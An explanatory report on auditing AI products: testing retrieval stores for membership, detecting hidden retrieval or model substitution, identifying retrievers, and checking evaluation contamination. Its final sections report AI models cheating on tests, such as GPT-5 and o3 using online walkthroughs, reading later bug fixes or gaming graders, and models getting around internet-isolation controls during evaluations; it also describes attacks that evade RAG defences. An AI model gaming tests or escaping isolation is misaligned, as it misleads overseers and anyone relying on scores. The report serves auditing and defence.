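LLM Dataset Inference got 28 of 32 verdicts right when the suspect and comparison texts came from the same source. It did worse on OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data. It reported that all three sizes had trained on the practice questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, though none had. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the practice questions differ from the test questions in difficulty or style, and that this difference caused the wrong verdicts. The method also did not detect a medical exam's practice questions in any of the seven medical models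 that had trained on them.

An auditor can reduce the risk of false positives by choosing the comparison texts at random. A newspaper could commission 400 crossword clues, publish 200 chosen at random, and keep the rest private. The two groups would then differ only by chance. With texts that already exist, the auditor can at least first run a blind classifier, which tries to tell the two groups apart without using the model. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) makes this check a condition of a valid audit. All six of the paper's first comparisons failed it because the texts used in training and the texts left out came from different collections. The researchers then split a single collection at random into two sets of 700 texts and trained the models on one of them.

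### Asking a retrieval system directly

Tests designed for training data don't work on retrieval stores, because the model was never trained on the stored documents. In *Generating Is Believing*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried the loss test, Min-K and two related methods on five retrieval systems and got AUCs between 0.49 and 0.58. To test for a document, a question has to make the system retrieve it and give an answer that depends on it.

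Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024), in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, quoted a passage, asked the model whether it appeared in the context, and told it to "Answer with Yes or No." They put 8,000 medical questions from patients into the retrieval database and kept 2,000 out, then did the same with company emails. As a defence, they also tried adding an instruction to the system's prompt not to answer questions about whether a text was in the context. The table shows the percentage of stored and unstored medical passages for which each model answered yes.

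| Model | Stored | Not stored | Stored, with defence | Not stored, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 100 | 61 | 67 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 42 | 10 | 11 | 1 |

The defence almost stopped the test from working on Llama but made it more useful on Flan, because a "yes" answer became much more reliable. An auditor who doesn't know the model or its instructions can't tell which row applies. The false positives may partly come from the question itself, since quoting a passage puts it into the prompt whether or not the passage is in the store.

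Suitable comparison texts are easier to obtain in these experiments than in tests of training data, because the researchers divided each collection at random into stored and unstored documents, so dates and styles were the same in both groups. An auditor of a commercial product doesn't control the store and has to find similar documents that are certainly not in it.

### Half a document, or a document with gaps

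*Generating Is Believing* describes a test called S²MIA, which gives the system the first part of a document and compares its answer with the document. If the system has retrieved the document, the wording should be similar, as measured by BLEU, which counts how many short sequences of words two texts share. The test also uses the perplexity of the answer, which tends to be lower when the model is drawing on retrieved text.

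Li and colleagues report that their test reaches an AUC of up to 0.89 on general-knowledge questions. The test uses perplexity, which requires token probabilities. Without perplexity, the AUC fell from 0.892 to 0.751 in one comparison. Two defences largely defeated the test, although the abstract lists both among three that it escapes. On one dataset, the AUC was at most 0.56 when the system rephrased the query before searching, and at most 0.60 when the model was prompted to summarise instead of repeating text.

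The masked-word test, MBA, relies on details that are harder to guess. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, hide between 5 and 20 words of a document and ask the system to fill them in. They use GPT-2, an older language model, to pick the words that are hardest to predict. They avoid hiding adjacent words, which models tend to mix up, and accept corrected spellings, because a model asked for the misprint "nearlt" will usually write "nearly". If the system fills in more than about half the gaps correctly, the auditor concludes that the document is in the store.

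On medical conversations, the system filled in about 90 per cent of the gaps for stored documents and 20 per cent for others. The AUC was between 0.86 and 0.90 on three datasets. Hiding words at random gave 0.68 to 0.75, because the model could guess many of them. Liu and colleagues also ran the earlier tests on the same system, which used GPT-4o-mini. The yes-or-no question scored 0.49 to 0.52, although Anderson and colleagues had reported an average of 0.80 with other models, so results for one retrieval system do not reliably predict results for another. S²MIA without token probabilities scored 0.46 to 0.67.

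### Stronger tests and defences since 2025

Similar documents in the store can cause both false positives and false negatives. If the store has a rival's report of the same football match, the system may answer questions about the newspaper's report correctly without having it. If the store does have the newspaper's report, other documents retrieved with it may distract the model. *DCMI* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by asking the system whether a passage is right, asking again with a few words changed, and using the difference in the model's confidence as the score. The model should be much less confident about the altered passage if the original is stored, whereas documents that are merely similar should have about the same effect both times.

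DCMI reached an AUC of 0.974 in its most favourable setting, where the tester had token probabilities and about 1,000 documents from the store. On MaxKB, a real retrieval platform, its success rate was at most 74 per cent.

*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more practical successor, MEntA. It uses five open questions about a document, such as which technique a paper proposes and what evidence it reports. A program splits each answer into single claims, and another model checks whether each claim follows from the document. Answers of "I don't know" count as evidence that the document was not used. On three collections of scientific and medical texts, MEntA reached an AUC of up to 0.991, compared with 0.915 for an earlier method built on yes-or-no questions.

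Many defences rely on recognising a suspicious query or disrupting its fixed wording, but MEntA's questions resemble an ordinary user's. When Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen queries, it caught only about 6 per cent of MEntA's. Mirabel, a detector that looks for queries unusually close to a single stored document, caught more but flagged up to 88 per cent of innocent queries. With one model, MEntA's AUC stayed near 0.90 even when the system rephrased queries, reordered the retrieved documents or added noise to its answers.

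Two other papers extend these ideas. *E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) turns a document's details into an exam of fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and uses the system's mark to judge whether it has the document. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) studies systems that retrieve worked examples for the model to imitate. Its tests can succeed even if the tester has only a paraphrase of the stored text. A defence that combines answers from several prompts substantially weakened the better of its two tests.

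Despite its high scores, MEntA may not identify retrieval in every product. Its prompt tells the system to answer only from the retrieved context, but a commercial chatbot may ignore this and answer from memory. A model that learned a well-known article in training could also pass the masked-word test or the exam without a retrieval store.

### Telling training from retrieval

The simplest way to rule out training is to test a document written after the model's measured cutoff. If a product can fill in details removed from an article published last week, it almost certainly got the text from somewhere other than its weights. The auditor should remove details that first appeared in that article, since new articles often repeat background from older ones.

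The owner of an older document can test whether a product fetches it by changing one detail and checking whether the product's answers change to match. A product that fetches the page should give the new version, while a model that relies on memory will keep giving the old one, because editing a page doesn't change the model's weights.

Suppose a publisher sells an online accounting course that first appeared in 2021. It contains 40 exercises about invented shops, each with an opening cash balance. The publisher suspects that a chatbot reads the course, although its provider says it has no access to outside documents. The publisher randomly picks 20 exercises and replaces each opening balance with a random figure between £10,000 and £99,999. Because the shops are fictional, the changes mislead nobody. The publisher keeps dated copies of both versions and leaves the other 20 unchanged as a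 control.

The auditor asks about each shop's opening balance before the edit, one day after it and four weeks after it, always in new conversations and without mentioning any figures. The table shows how four possible products would answer about the 20 edited exercises. The remaining answers match neither version.

| Product | Before the edit | One day after | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
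| A | 6 old | 6 old, 0 new | 6 old, 0 new |
| B | 17 old | 1 old, 16 new | 0 old, 17 new |
| C | 17 old | 17 old, 0 new | 1 old, 16 new |
| D | 17 old | 17 old, 0 new | 17 old, 0 new |

Product A is probably answering from its training data. It gave some of the original figures, perhaps learned from copies of the course on other websites, and the edit did not change its answers.

Product B must have received the edited text. The chance of guessing even one new figure is 1 in 90,000, and nobody could have retrained the model to memorise 16 obscure numbers and released it in a day. The product may be reading the publisher's page or a copy made after the edit. To find out which, the publisher would need a canary that exists only on its own page.

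Product C probably uses a store that somebody refreshed during the four weeks. Somebody could have retrained the model in that time, but it would be unlikely to memorise so many figures from pages that had only just changed.

Product D's model may have memorized the text, or the product may be using a stored copy that nobody has updated. The edit can't distinguish between these explanations. But if the publisher added exercises after the model's training cutoff and before the suspected copy was made, the auditor can ask about them, and correct answers would point to a stored copy.

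The control exercises, which are left unedited, help show whether Product B's answers changed for some reason other than the edits. If it stops giving the old figures for the edited exercises and also starts failing on the unedited ones, it may have lost access to the course, or the provider may have changed the model. The appearance of the new figures is much stronger evidence of retrieval than the disappearance of the old ones.

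An old answer doesn't rule out retrieval either, because a model may fetch the new page and still repeat what it remembers. One model found Paris in a list of Olympic hosts but still answered Tokyo. The test is therefore most sensitive when it uses details that the model couldn't give without the page. The auditor can check for these by asking a reference model that has no retrieval.

### Knowledge learned from another model

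Even if an auditor shows that some knowledge is in the weights, the model may never have trained on the document itself. Developers often train one model on the answers of another, a practice called distillation. Suppose the model that supplies the answers, called the teacher, was trained on the newspaper's articles. If a developer asks the teacher thousands of questions about current affairs and trains a new model on the replies, facts and even phrases from the articles can pass to the new model. The developer could truthfully say that it never collected the articles.

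The teacher may also have had a web search tool when it answered. The new model could then describe events later than the rest of its training data, without being able to search. An auditor who measures the new model's cutoff would find unexpectedly recent information, but nothing from after the teacher's last answers, and the new model's answers would not reflect later edits to a page.

Identifying the teacher from the new model alone is very hard. An earlier version helps, because the auditor can compare how strongly each version favours the outputs of several possible teachers. If the newer version favours one teacher's outputs much more than the earlier version did, that teacher is the most likely source. The auditor would still have to find out whether the teacher learned the newspaper's facts from the articles themselves or from somebody else's account of them.

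## Comparing answers with those of a model that works from memory

An auditor has to suspect a particular document before testing for it. An auditor who suspects only that a product looks things up somewhere can compare its answers with those of a reference model known to have no retrieval. Retrieved text tends to change a model's wording, confidence and accuracy, so the two sets of answers may differ over many questions even if no single answer contains a fact that only a search could supply.

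Jiang and colleagues developed six tests of this kind, which they call RAG-ID. Their example is a question about which of two writers, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers, was from England. A model working from memory replies that it doesn't know, while a model with retrieved passages names Childers. One correct answer doesn't show that a model used retrieval, because the fact is old and widely published and the model could have learned it in training. The evidence has to come from a pattern across many such questions.

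### Choosing the reference model

The best comparison is with the same model with retrieval switched off, which is how Kale measured what web search adds. The auditor can use an offline copy if the weights are public, or otherwise the maker's API with all tools disabled. If nobody outside the company knows which model the product uses, the auditor has to use several substitute models instead.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains that a model selects each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same question often produces different answers, even from the same model. The auditor should put every question to the reference model at least twice to learn how much its answers vary without any retrieval. The auditor should also ask both models for the same length and format, since a one-line answer and a five-paragraph answer will look different whatever their sources.

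### Six tests for retrieval

Jiang and colleagues ran six models, all from 2024 or earlier, with and without retrieval. They used three public question sets, each with a matching database of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages from Wikipedia or the web. Their tests vary with what the auditor has available.

| What the auditor has | Test | Sign of retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| The product's text and the correct answers | Correctness | The answer is right |
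| Log-probabilities | Confidence | A small neural network recognises the pattern of token probabilities |
| The product's text | Perplexity | GPT-2 finds the wording harder to predict |
| The product's text | Embedding | The answer is far in meaning from the reference model's |
| The product's text | Ignoring the context | The answer changes when the question tells the model to disregard supplied text |
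| The product's text | Misleading the retriever | The answer changes when irrelevant words in the question attract the wrong passages |

The correctness test is the simplest and the weakest. With retrieval, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of correct answers on one collection rose from 25 to 42 per cent, but GPT-4o's fell slightly, from 43.5 to 42.5 per cent. Suppose GPT-3.5 Turbo produces half of a set of answers with retrieval and half without. An auditor who treats correct answers as signs of retrieval, and wrong answers as signs of its absence, will be right about 59 per cent of the time. With GPT-4o, the auditor will be right just under 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

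Retrieved text often makes a model more confident, which raises the probabilities of the tokens it chooses, but it can also lower them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average probabilities rose on two question collections and fell on the third, so Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network to look for subtler patterns. When they knew both the model and the database, the network was more than 70 per cent accurate in 10 of 18 combinations of model and question collection.

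For the perplexity test, the auditor runs GPT-2 separately on the finished answers, so the product doesn't have to supply log-probabilities. Answers from memory tend to resemble common training text, which GPT-2 also learned from, so they are usually more predictable to GPT-2 than answers based on retrieved passages. The test worked well for Llama 2 7B (78 to 92 per cent accuracy) but hardly at all for GPT-4o (50 to 56 per cent).

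The last two tests compare the product's answers with and without a change to the prompt. One adds an instruction to ignore supplied text, and the other adds a few irrelevant words to the question. Either change should make little difference if the product has no retrieval, but can remove or replace the passages behind the answer if it does. The results were uneven. The instruction to ignore supplied text gave 50 per cent accuracy for Mistral 7B on all three collections, and using irrelevant words to mislead the retriever did little better than chance for several models on one collection.

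### The embedding test step by step

The embedding test was the most accurate of the six. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The auditor asks the product and the reference model the same question and passes both answers through an embedding model. Jiang and colleagues used a small public one that turns each answer into 384 numbers. The test then computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

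similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

Suppose each answer is represented by only two numbers, (3, 4) for the reference model's answer and (4, 3) for the product's. Their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the product's answer is (5, 0) instead, the similarity is 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.6.

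The auditor needs a similarity threshold below which an answer counts as a sign of retrieval. To set it, the auditor collects answers from a system with retrieval and one without, and measures how similar each answer is to the reference model's. Suppose the five answers from memory score 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.78, and the five with retrieval score 0.91, 0.74, 0.60, 0.42 and 0.15. The best threshold maximises the true positive rate (the share of retrieval answers that the test flags) minus the false positive rate (the share of memory answers that it flags). A threshold of 0.76 flags four of the five retrieval answers and none of the memory answers, for a difference of 0.8. A threshold of 0.92 flags all five retrieval answers but also two from memory, for a difference of 0.6, so the auditor chooses 0.76.

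One answer is weak evidence, so Jiang and colleagues ask ten questions and take a majority vote. Suppose the product's ten answers score 0.98, 0.71, 0.55, 0.93, 0.40, 0.66, 0.88, 0.12, 0.69 and 0.74. Seven are below the threshold of 0.76, so the majority vote classifies the product as using retrieval.

If each verdict is right 80 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, at least six of the ten will be right about 97 per cent of the time. Voting can also make a test worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo with retrieval answered 42 per cent of one collection correctly, so a correctness test that requires six right answers out of ten would detect the retrieval only about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for a single question. In the experiments, asking ten questions instead of one raised accuracy by up to 19 percentage points, depending on the test and the model, and asking 20 added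 little more.

Answers from memory were much more similar to the reference answers than answers with retrieval were. On one collection, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers had an average similarity of 0.92 from memory and 0.53 with retrieval. For Mistral 7B, the averages were 0.96 and 0.70.

### Why it matters most to know the model

The tests' accuracy depends heavily on what the auditor knows. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the models and question collections. Always giving the same verdict would score 50 per cent.

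| What the auditor knows | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answers | Correctness | At most 67% |
| The model and the database | Embedding | Above 90%, often near 100% |
| The model but not the database | Embedding | 85 to 99.97%; above 95% in 17 of 18 cases |
| The database but not the model | Embedding | 46 to 76% |
| Neither, with the six older models | Embedding | 56 to 99% |
| Neither, with GPT-5 | Embedding | 74 to 83% |

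Not knowing the database weakens the test only a little, because the test measures how much an answer differs from the one the model would give from memory, and many different passages can cause a difference. The test suffers much more when the model is unknown, because the answers of two models that both work from memory differ in their facts, their phrasing and when they state that the model doesn't know. If the two models' answers usually have a similarity of 0.7, a score of 0.7 no longer indicates retrieval.

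Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by asking several stand-in models and keeping the highest similarity to any of them, hoping that at least one resembles the hidden model. To set the threshold, they treat each stand-in in turn as the unknown product and average the results. Even so, accuracy on one of the three collections stayed between 46 and 60 per cent.

The test did better when the auditor knew neither the model nor the database than when the auditor knew the database, which seems odd. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the wider range of questions helped. This may be because an auditor who doesn't know the database asks questions written for other databases, and the retrieval systems in the study were instructed to reply "I don't know" if the retrieved passages held no answer. That reply is easy to distinguish from a reference model's attempt to answer from memory. A commercial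 product that answers from its own knowledge when a search finds nothing useful couldn't be detected this way.

An auditor can try to identify the model first. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) generates ordinary questions from the product's field, then gives the product's replies to 27 candidate models and checks which candidate responds most consistently with them. Across 18 system prompts, it ranked the right model first 80.6 per cent of the time and in the top five 92.1 per cent of the time. An auditor could use those five as the stand-ins. But retrieval may make identification harder. When Jiang and colleagues used a simpler method to identify the model behind their own retrieval systems, they chose correctly among six candidates only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

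### From the laboratory to a real service

Half the systems in these experiments had retrieval and half didn't. Both groups used the same models, nearly the same instructions and a setting that kept random variation low. The accuracy figures apply to those conditions. If hidden retrieval is rare among real products, a positive result from an equally accurate test is less likely to be correct.

They also give missed retrieval and false alarms equal weight, although an auditor may think it worse to accuse an honest vendor. When Jiang and colleagues instead fixed the false positive rate at 20 per cent, with the model and database known, the embedding test still found at least 84 per cent of cases in 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception was GPT-4o on one collection, where it found only 29 per cent. Few auditors would accept false alarms for one in five honest products, and the researchers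 report no results at a stricter limit.

A real product is also likely to have a system prompt that the reference model lacks. A prompt that makes the model talk like a travel agent, refuse medical questions or always recommend the vendor's goods will make its answers less similar to the reference model's, even if it retrieves nothing. The vendor may also have trained the model further on its own material, which would have the same effect. The threshold set in a laboratory doesn't account for these differences, so the auditor should calibrate it on products of the same type known to work from memory, if any exist.

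The method did cope well with changes to the retrieval. Replacing the component that selects passages, or retrieving one or ten passages instead of five, usually changed the accuracy by only a few points. On two designs that search repeatedly while the model is writing, the method was right 94 and 97 per cent of the time with GPT-4o. But these systems were all built to use retrieval on the test questions. If a product searched only for some requests, retrieval would leave most of its answers unchanged, and a majority vote would then report no retrieval.

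### Ruling out a different model

The main alternative explanation for low similarity is model substitution. The answers can differ from the reference model's because the provider is serving a cheaper model or a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

If the named model has public weights, the auditor can test whether the service's answers fit the range expected from that model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. The auditor draws one answer to each question from the service and many from a local copy of the model, then scores each answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its words appear. The service's score is then ranked among the local ones, so a score higher than 73 of 100 local scores has a rank of 0.73. If the service runs the same model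 with the same settings, the ranks over many questions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ranks that bunch together show that something differs between the service and the local copy.

Zhu and colleagues tested this method on quantised, retrained and replaced models, and on models with a hidden system prompt. Text added by retrieval would also change the distribution of answers, so a failed test indicates a difference but not its cause.

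*KBF* (Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting), by Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), takes a different approach that also works for commercial models. It uses obscure numerical facts near the edge of what a model knows, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. A model keeps giving the same answer to some of these questions, while other models often give a different one. Easier questions don't separate models because every model can answer them, and a model's answers to very hard ones change from one attempt to the next. The answer doesn't have to be right, since a model that repeats the same mistake is just as recognisable.

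To build the test, the auditor has the official version of the model propose such facts, then keeps only those for which the model gives the same answer each time it is asked. By default, the auditor also drops any question to which a small, cheap model gives the same answer. The auditor then asks the official version the remaining questions once more to measure how often it contradicts its earlier answers.

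Suppose there are 200 questions and the official version contradicts itself on 6 of them, or 3 per cent. That rate could be low by chance, so KBF instead uses the highest rate still plausible at 99 per cent confidence, which here is about 7.1 per cent. The auditor then asks the suspect service the same 200 questions. If the true mismatch rate were 7.1 per cent, 21 or more mismatches would occur just under 5 per cent of the time, so the test reports a difference when there are at least 21.

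Fang and colleagues tried the method on 16 commercial models. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the named model or in the same price class, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. In September 2026 they repeated the checks with new questions on 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, again without a false alarm. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting preparation of the questions.

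KBF is worse at detecting when a model has been replaced by a better one, which is the kind of substitution that could explain surplus knowledge. It missed 13 of 85 upgrades to a model in a higher price class. All 13 misses involved three smaller models, because a stronger model can reproduce many of a weaker model's correct answers.

In the field, Fang and colleagues audited 28 endpoints (a particular model at a particular reseller) on six platforms. KBF flagged seven of them, six Claude models and one GLM-4.7. On one platform, the endpoint sold as Claude Opus 4.6 gave mismatching answers to 47.9 per cent of the questions, compared with 4.3 per cent when the official version was checked against itself. Two of the other flagged endpoints were close to the threshold. The researchers describe the method as a way to decide which services need a closer look, and don't treat a flag as proof of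 substitution.

A service with no undisclosed sources may still be flagged because the official model has changed since the auditor questioned it. GLM-5's rate of disagreement with its own earlier answers rose from 4.2 to 16.5 per cent between March and September 2026. An auditor should therefore question the official model again at about the same time as the suspect service.

### When the right model has a search tool

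KBF can't replace a test for retrieval, because the right model may pass it with retrieval on. Fang and colleagues tested five models in six configurations, two of which added retrieved text to the prompt, and none caused a false alarm. They also state that a service that secretly adds retrieval to a model sold without it is no longer the same service. Whether KBF detects the retrieval depends on whether the retrieved text supplies the facts KBF tests. A store of company policies is unlikely to contain the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, but a web search might find it.

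The direction of the mismatches can give a further clue. The auditor looks up the true values and separates the questions that the official version gets right from those on which it repeats a mistake. The table shows what to expect under each explanation.

| What is answering | Official version's right answers | Official version's repeated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The named model, from memory | Mostly the same | Mostly the same |
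| The named model with web search | Mostly the same | Often replaced by correct values |
| A weaker model | Often replaced by wrong values | Mostly replaced by other wrong values |
| A stronger model | Mostly the same | Sometimes replaced by correct values |

Web search and a stronger model produce similar patterns in the answers, but the auditor can tell them apart by asking about something recent, such as last month's lottery draws.

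If a service passes KBF but its answers to ordinary questions are unusually far from the reference model's, a complete change of model is less likely to be the cause. Retrieval, a long system prompt or further training could still explain the difference. A service that sends only some requests to another model may also pass. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the share of requests sent to the substitute had to reach between 15 and 55 per cent before KBF detected the mixture 95 per cent of the time.

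### Identifying the retriever

Once the tests indicate that a product uses retrieval, an auditor may be able to identify its retriever, the component that chooses passages. In many systems this is an embedding model, which turns the question and all the stored passages into lists of numbers, then selects the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) presents TellTail, a method for identifying the retriever from a product's answers.

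TellTail exploits the odd ways each retriever misjudges unusual text. For every candidate retriever, it constructs questions about one topic with an ending that this retriever places close to passages about another. In the experiment, the questions were about George Washington and the other topic was Harry Potter. When the system used the retriever the questions were built for, about 90 of the 100 closest passages were about Harry Potter, compared with about 4 for other retrievers. The questions also ask the model to describe the text it has received, so the change of topic shows in the answer.

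The researchers tested 53 retrievers and had prepared ten questions for each of 19 of them. For the other 34, the right result was "unknown". Using only the answers, TellTail was right in 49 of the 53 cases, or 92.5 per cent. By comparison, a method that always reported "unknown" would have been right in 34 cases, or 64 per cent.

In a more realistic trial with OpenWebUI, a popular application for asking a model about one's own documents, the success rate was 83 per cent. The application rewrites users' questions before searching, which damaged some of the specially constructed endings. In six of the nine failures, TellTail wrongly identified an unlisted retriever as one of the 19, so a match isn't conclusive.

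A match gives an auditor further evidence that the model is using retrieval at all. Garra and colleagues exclude words connected with the second topic from the endings, so a model that works from memory is unlikely to start describing Harry Potter. The auditor can also compare the matched retriever with any that the vendor promised or, if the vendor denies using retrieval, ask why the product behaves like one that contains that retriever. If the match changes from one month to the next, the vendor has probably rebuilt the system.

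This method doesn't reveal which documents are in the store or who put them there. The auditor also has to know a topic that the store covers, since no ending can retrieve passages that aren't there. The researchers tested only systems that rely mainly on embeddings, so the results may not apply to a product that searches by keywords or sends its queries to a web search engine.

### Response times and token counts

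A customer can also record a product's response time and the number of tokens billed. These are not part of the answer's text, but the customer can get them without the vendor's help or access to its machines.

Retrieval can delay an answer because the search takes time and the passages it finds make the prompt longer. *Mirage* (2026) explains that the time to the first token consists mostly of waiting in a queue and processing the prompt, and that longer prompts take more processing. If a product displays its answer as it is being written, the auditor can measure the delay before the first word separately from the time the rest takes, which depends mainly on the answer's length and has little to do with retrieval.

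A search may add only a little to a model's response time. In September 2026, *Held While Waiting* (2026) timed 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 30 calls to two public web addresses, which stood in for tools. The median was 4.23 seconds for a model call, including writing the answer, and 0.97 seconds for a tool call. One hidden lookup of that length could easily go unnoticed, because response times also vary with answer length and server load. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding assistants, found that a few slow calls account for most of the time spent on tools, and that times vary considerably even among calls of the same type.

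An auditor has to compare response times on many questions of two kinds, such as simple arithmetic and obscure history. The questions should be about equally long, require one-word answers and alternate between the two kinds over several days, so that busy periods affect both equally. If the model consistently takes a second longer to start answering the history questions, it may be looking up the answers, or it may be reasoning for longer first. The auditor can check the second explanation by putting the same questions to the reference model.

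Token counts can be more informative if the provider reports them honestly and lists input and output separately. Suppose an auditor sends questions of about 20 tokens each, and the bill shows 320 input tokens every time. The extra 300 are probably a fixed system prompt. If the bill instead shows 320 for arithmetic questions but 1,900 to 2,600 for history questions, the software is adding text that depends on the question, as a retrieval system would. With memory and past chats switched off, few other things would make the input grow this way.

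A large number of output tokens is weaker evidence. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), OpenAI and Google both bill a model's hidden reasoning as output. A short answer billed as 3,000 output tokens may therefore have involved a lot of reasoning and no search.

The provider may also misreport the counts. Sun and colleagues warn that it can inflate the number of hidden tokens and the number of hidden calls to models or tools. *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider could evade a particular statistical audit while raising the total by 50.85 per cent, even when the customer could read the full reasoning. The provider would over-report on some requests and under-report on others. A provider that wants to conceal a search tool could also leave the retrieved text out of the count and pay for it itself.

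## Checking that a closed-book test stayed closed

If a model looks up answers during a closed-book test, its score will mislead anyone who relies on that score to choose a model. The evaluator may spot the lookups in the transcript, but someone who sees only the published score has to rely on what the evaluator says about the test conditions.

### Five kinds of contamination

A test is contaminated when the model gets information about the answers by some route other than the ability the test is meant to measure. In August 2026, Angulo and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that sorts contamination by which precautions fail to stop it.

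| Type | What reaches the model | Example | What can prevent or reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, in any wording | A public test ends up in the training data | Keeping the test private |
| Derivative | The documents behind the question | A private genetics test uses published case reports | Questions that no single document answers |
| Temporal | The outcome the question asks about | A "forecast" concerns an event the model has read about | Questions still unresolved at the cutoff |
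| Distributional | Many questions of the same pattern | A new word problem follows a familiar template | Changing the names and numbers and comparing scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | The model finds the answer key online | Isolation, a clean test environment and a review of the transcript |

Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. Direct, derivative, temporal and distributional contamination all happen during training, and membership tests check for them there. Acquired contamination happens while the model is taking the test, so it can affect questions written long after training ended. If somebody writes a test in the morning and posts it online with its answers, a model with web access could find them that evening.

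### Answers in the test environment and on the web

Many tests now give a model a computer to work on, and the answer may already be on it. In SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real bugs in open-source software, some models looked through the project's stored history and found later changes to the code. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a similar leak in its own copy of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Somebody had accidentally left one challenge's solution in a configuration file that models could open. The evaluator has to remove such files, because cutting off the internet doesn't stop a model from reading them.

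A model with internet access can also look for the answers online. Cybench's challenges come from past competitions in which contestants had to find a secret string, called the flag, and many contestants later published walkthroughs. CAISI used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating and had people check the cases the tool reported as successful cheating. GPT-5 had used walkthroughs or flags it found online to solve challenges three times, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had done so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the software that already contained the bug fix.

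*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's summary of this work for CAISI, puts successes of this kind at 0.3 per cent of Cybench transcripts and 0.1 per cent of SWE-bench Verified transcripts. They give these as lower bounds because the tool may have missed some cases. The models were also from 2025 or earlier. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the UK AI Security Institute has since seen Anthropic and OpenAI models search the internet for solutions in its own hacking tests.

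CAISI allowed internet access in the Cybench tests and didn't tell the models that walkthroughs were off limits. It still counts these solutions as cheating because, as it explains in the *Background* to its findings, a score's validity depends on what the evaluator meant to measure, regardless of how the model understood the rules.

CAISI treats grader gaming separately. Grader gaming means getting credit from the scoring program without doing the task, for example by crashing a server with a flood of data when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. It also inflates scores, but it isn't evidence of an information source, because the model doesn't need to obtain the answer.

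A model may still be able to search the web during a test declared isolated from the internet, because the isolation can fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations.

### Why a test's authors cannot certify a score

Test designers can check their questions for some kinds of contamination before release, but they can't know what will happen when somebody else runs the test. One laboratory may allow internet access and another may not. Even with the same settings, one model may search for the answers while another works them out. Angulo and colleagues therefore want the organisation that publishes a score to report on acquired contamination for that run.

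Evaluators can easily run the same test under different conditions. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that models could install the software they needed, while other evaluators ran it offline. CAISI explains in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it learned of the difference from transcripts the others had posted, because the test's documentation didn't clearly state which setting to use.

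Since then, CAISI has moved its coding tests fully offline. Its hacking tests still let models install software and visit a list of approved sites, because models also have legitimate uses for the internet, such as reading manuals, and blocking all access could make them look less capable than they are. CAISI also tells models the rules more clearly. Angulo and colleagues don't count this as a control, because instructions work only if the model obeys them.

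### How often search agents found the answers

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often three Perplexity products that search the web before answering retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. They counted a question as contaminated if this happened. The three public tests were Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts; SimpleQA, which has short factual questions; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

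| Product | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

The official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face require users to request access. The leaks came from copies that other people had uploaded without this restriction, and some uploaders had also removed the canary string. In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer to an HLE question, found a different answer in an uploaded copy, and gave that instead.

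Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 percentage points higher on the contaminated HLE questions than on the rest. The contaminated questions may have been easier, so this gap alone doesn't show that the leaks helped. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and asked the contaminated questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15 per cent.

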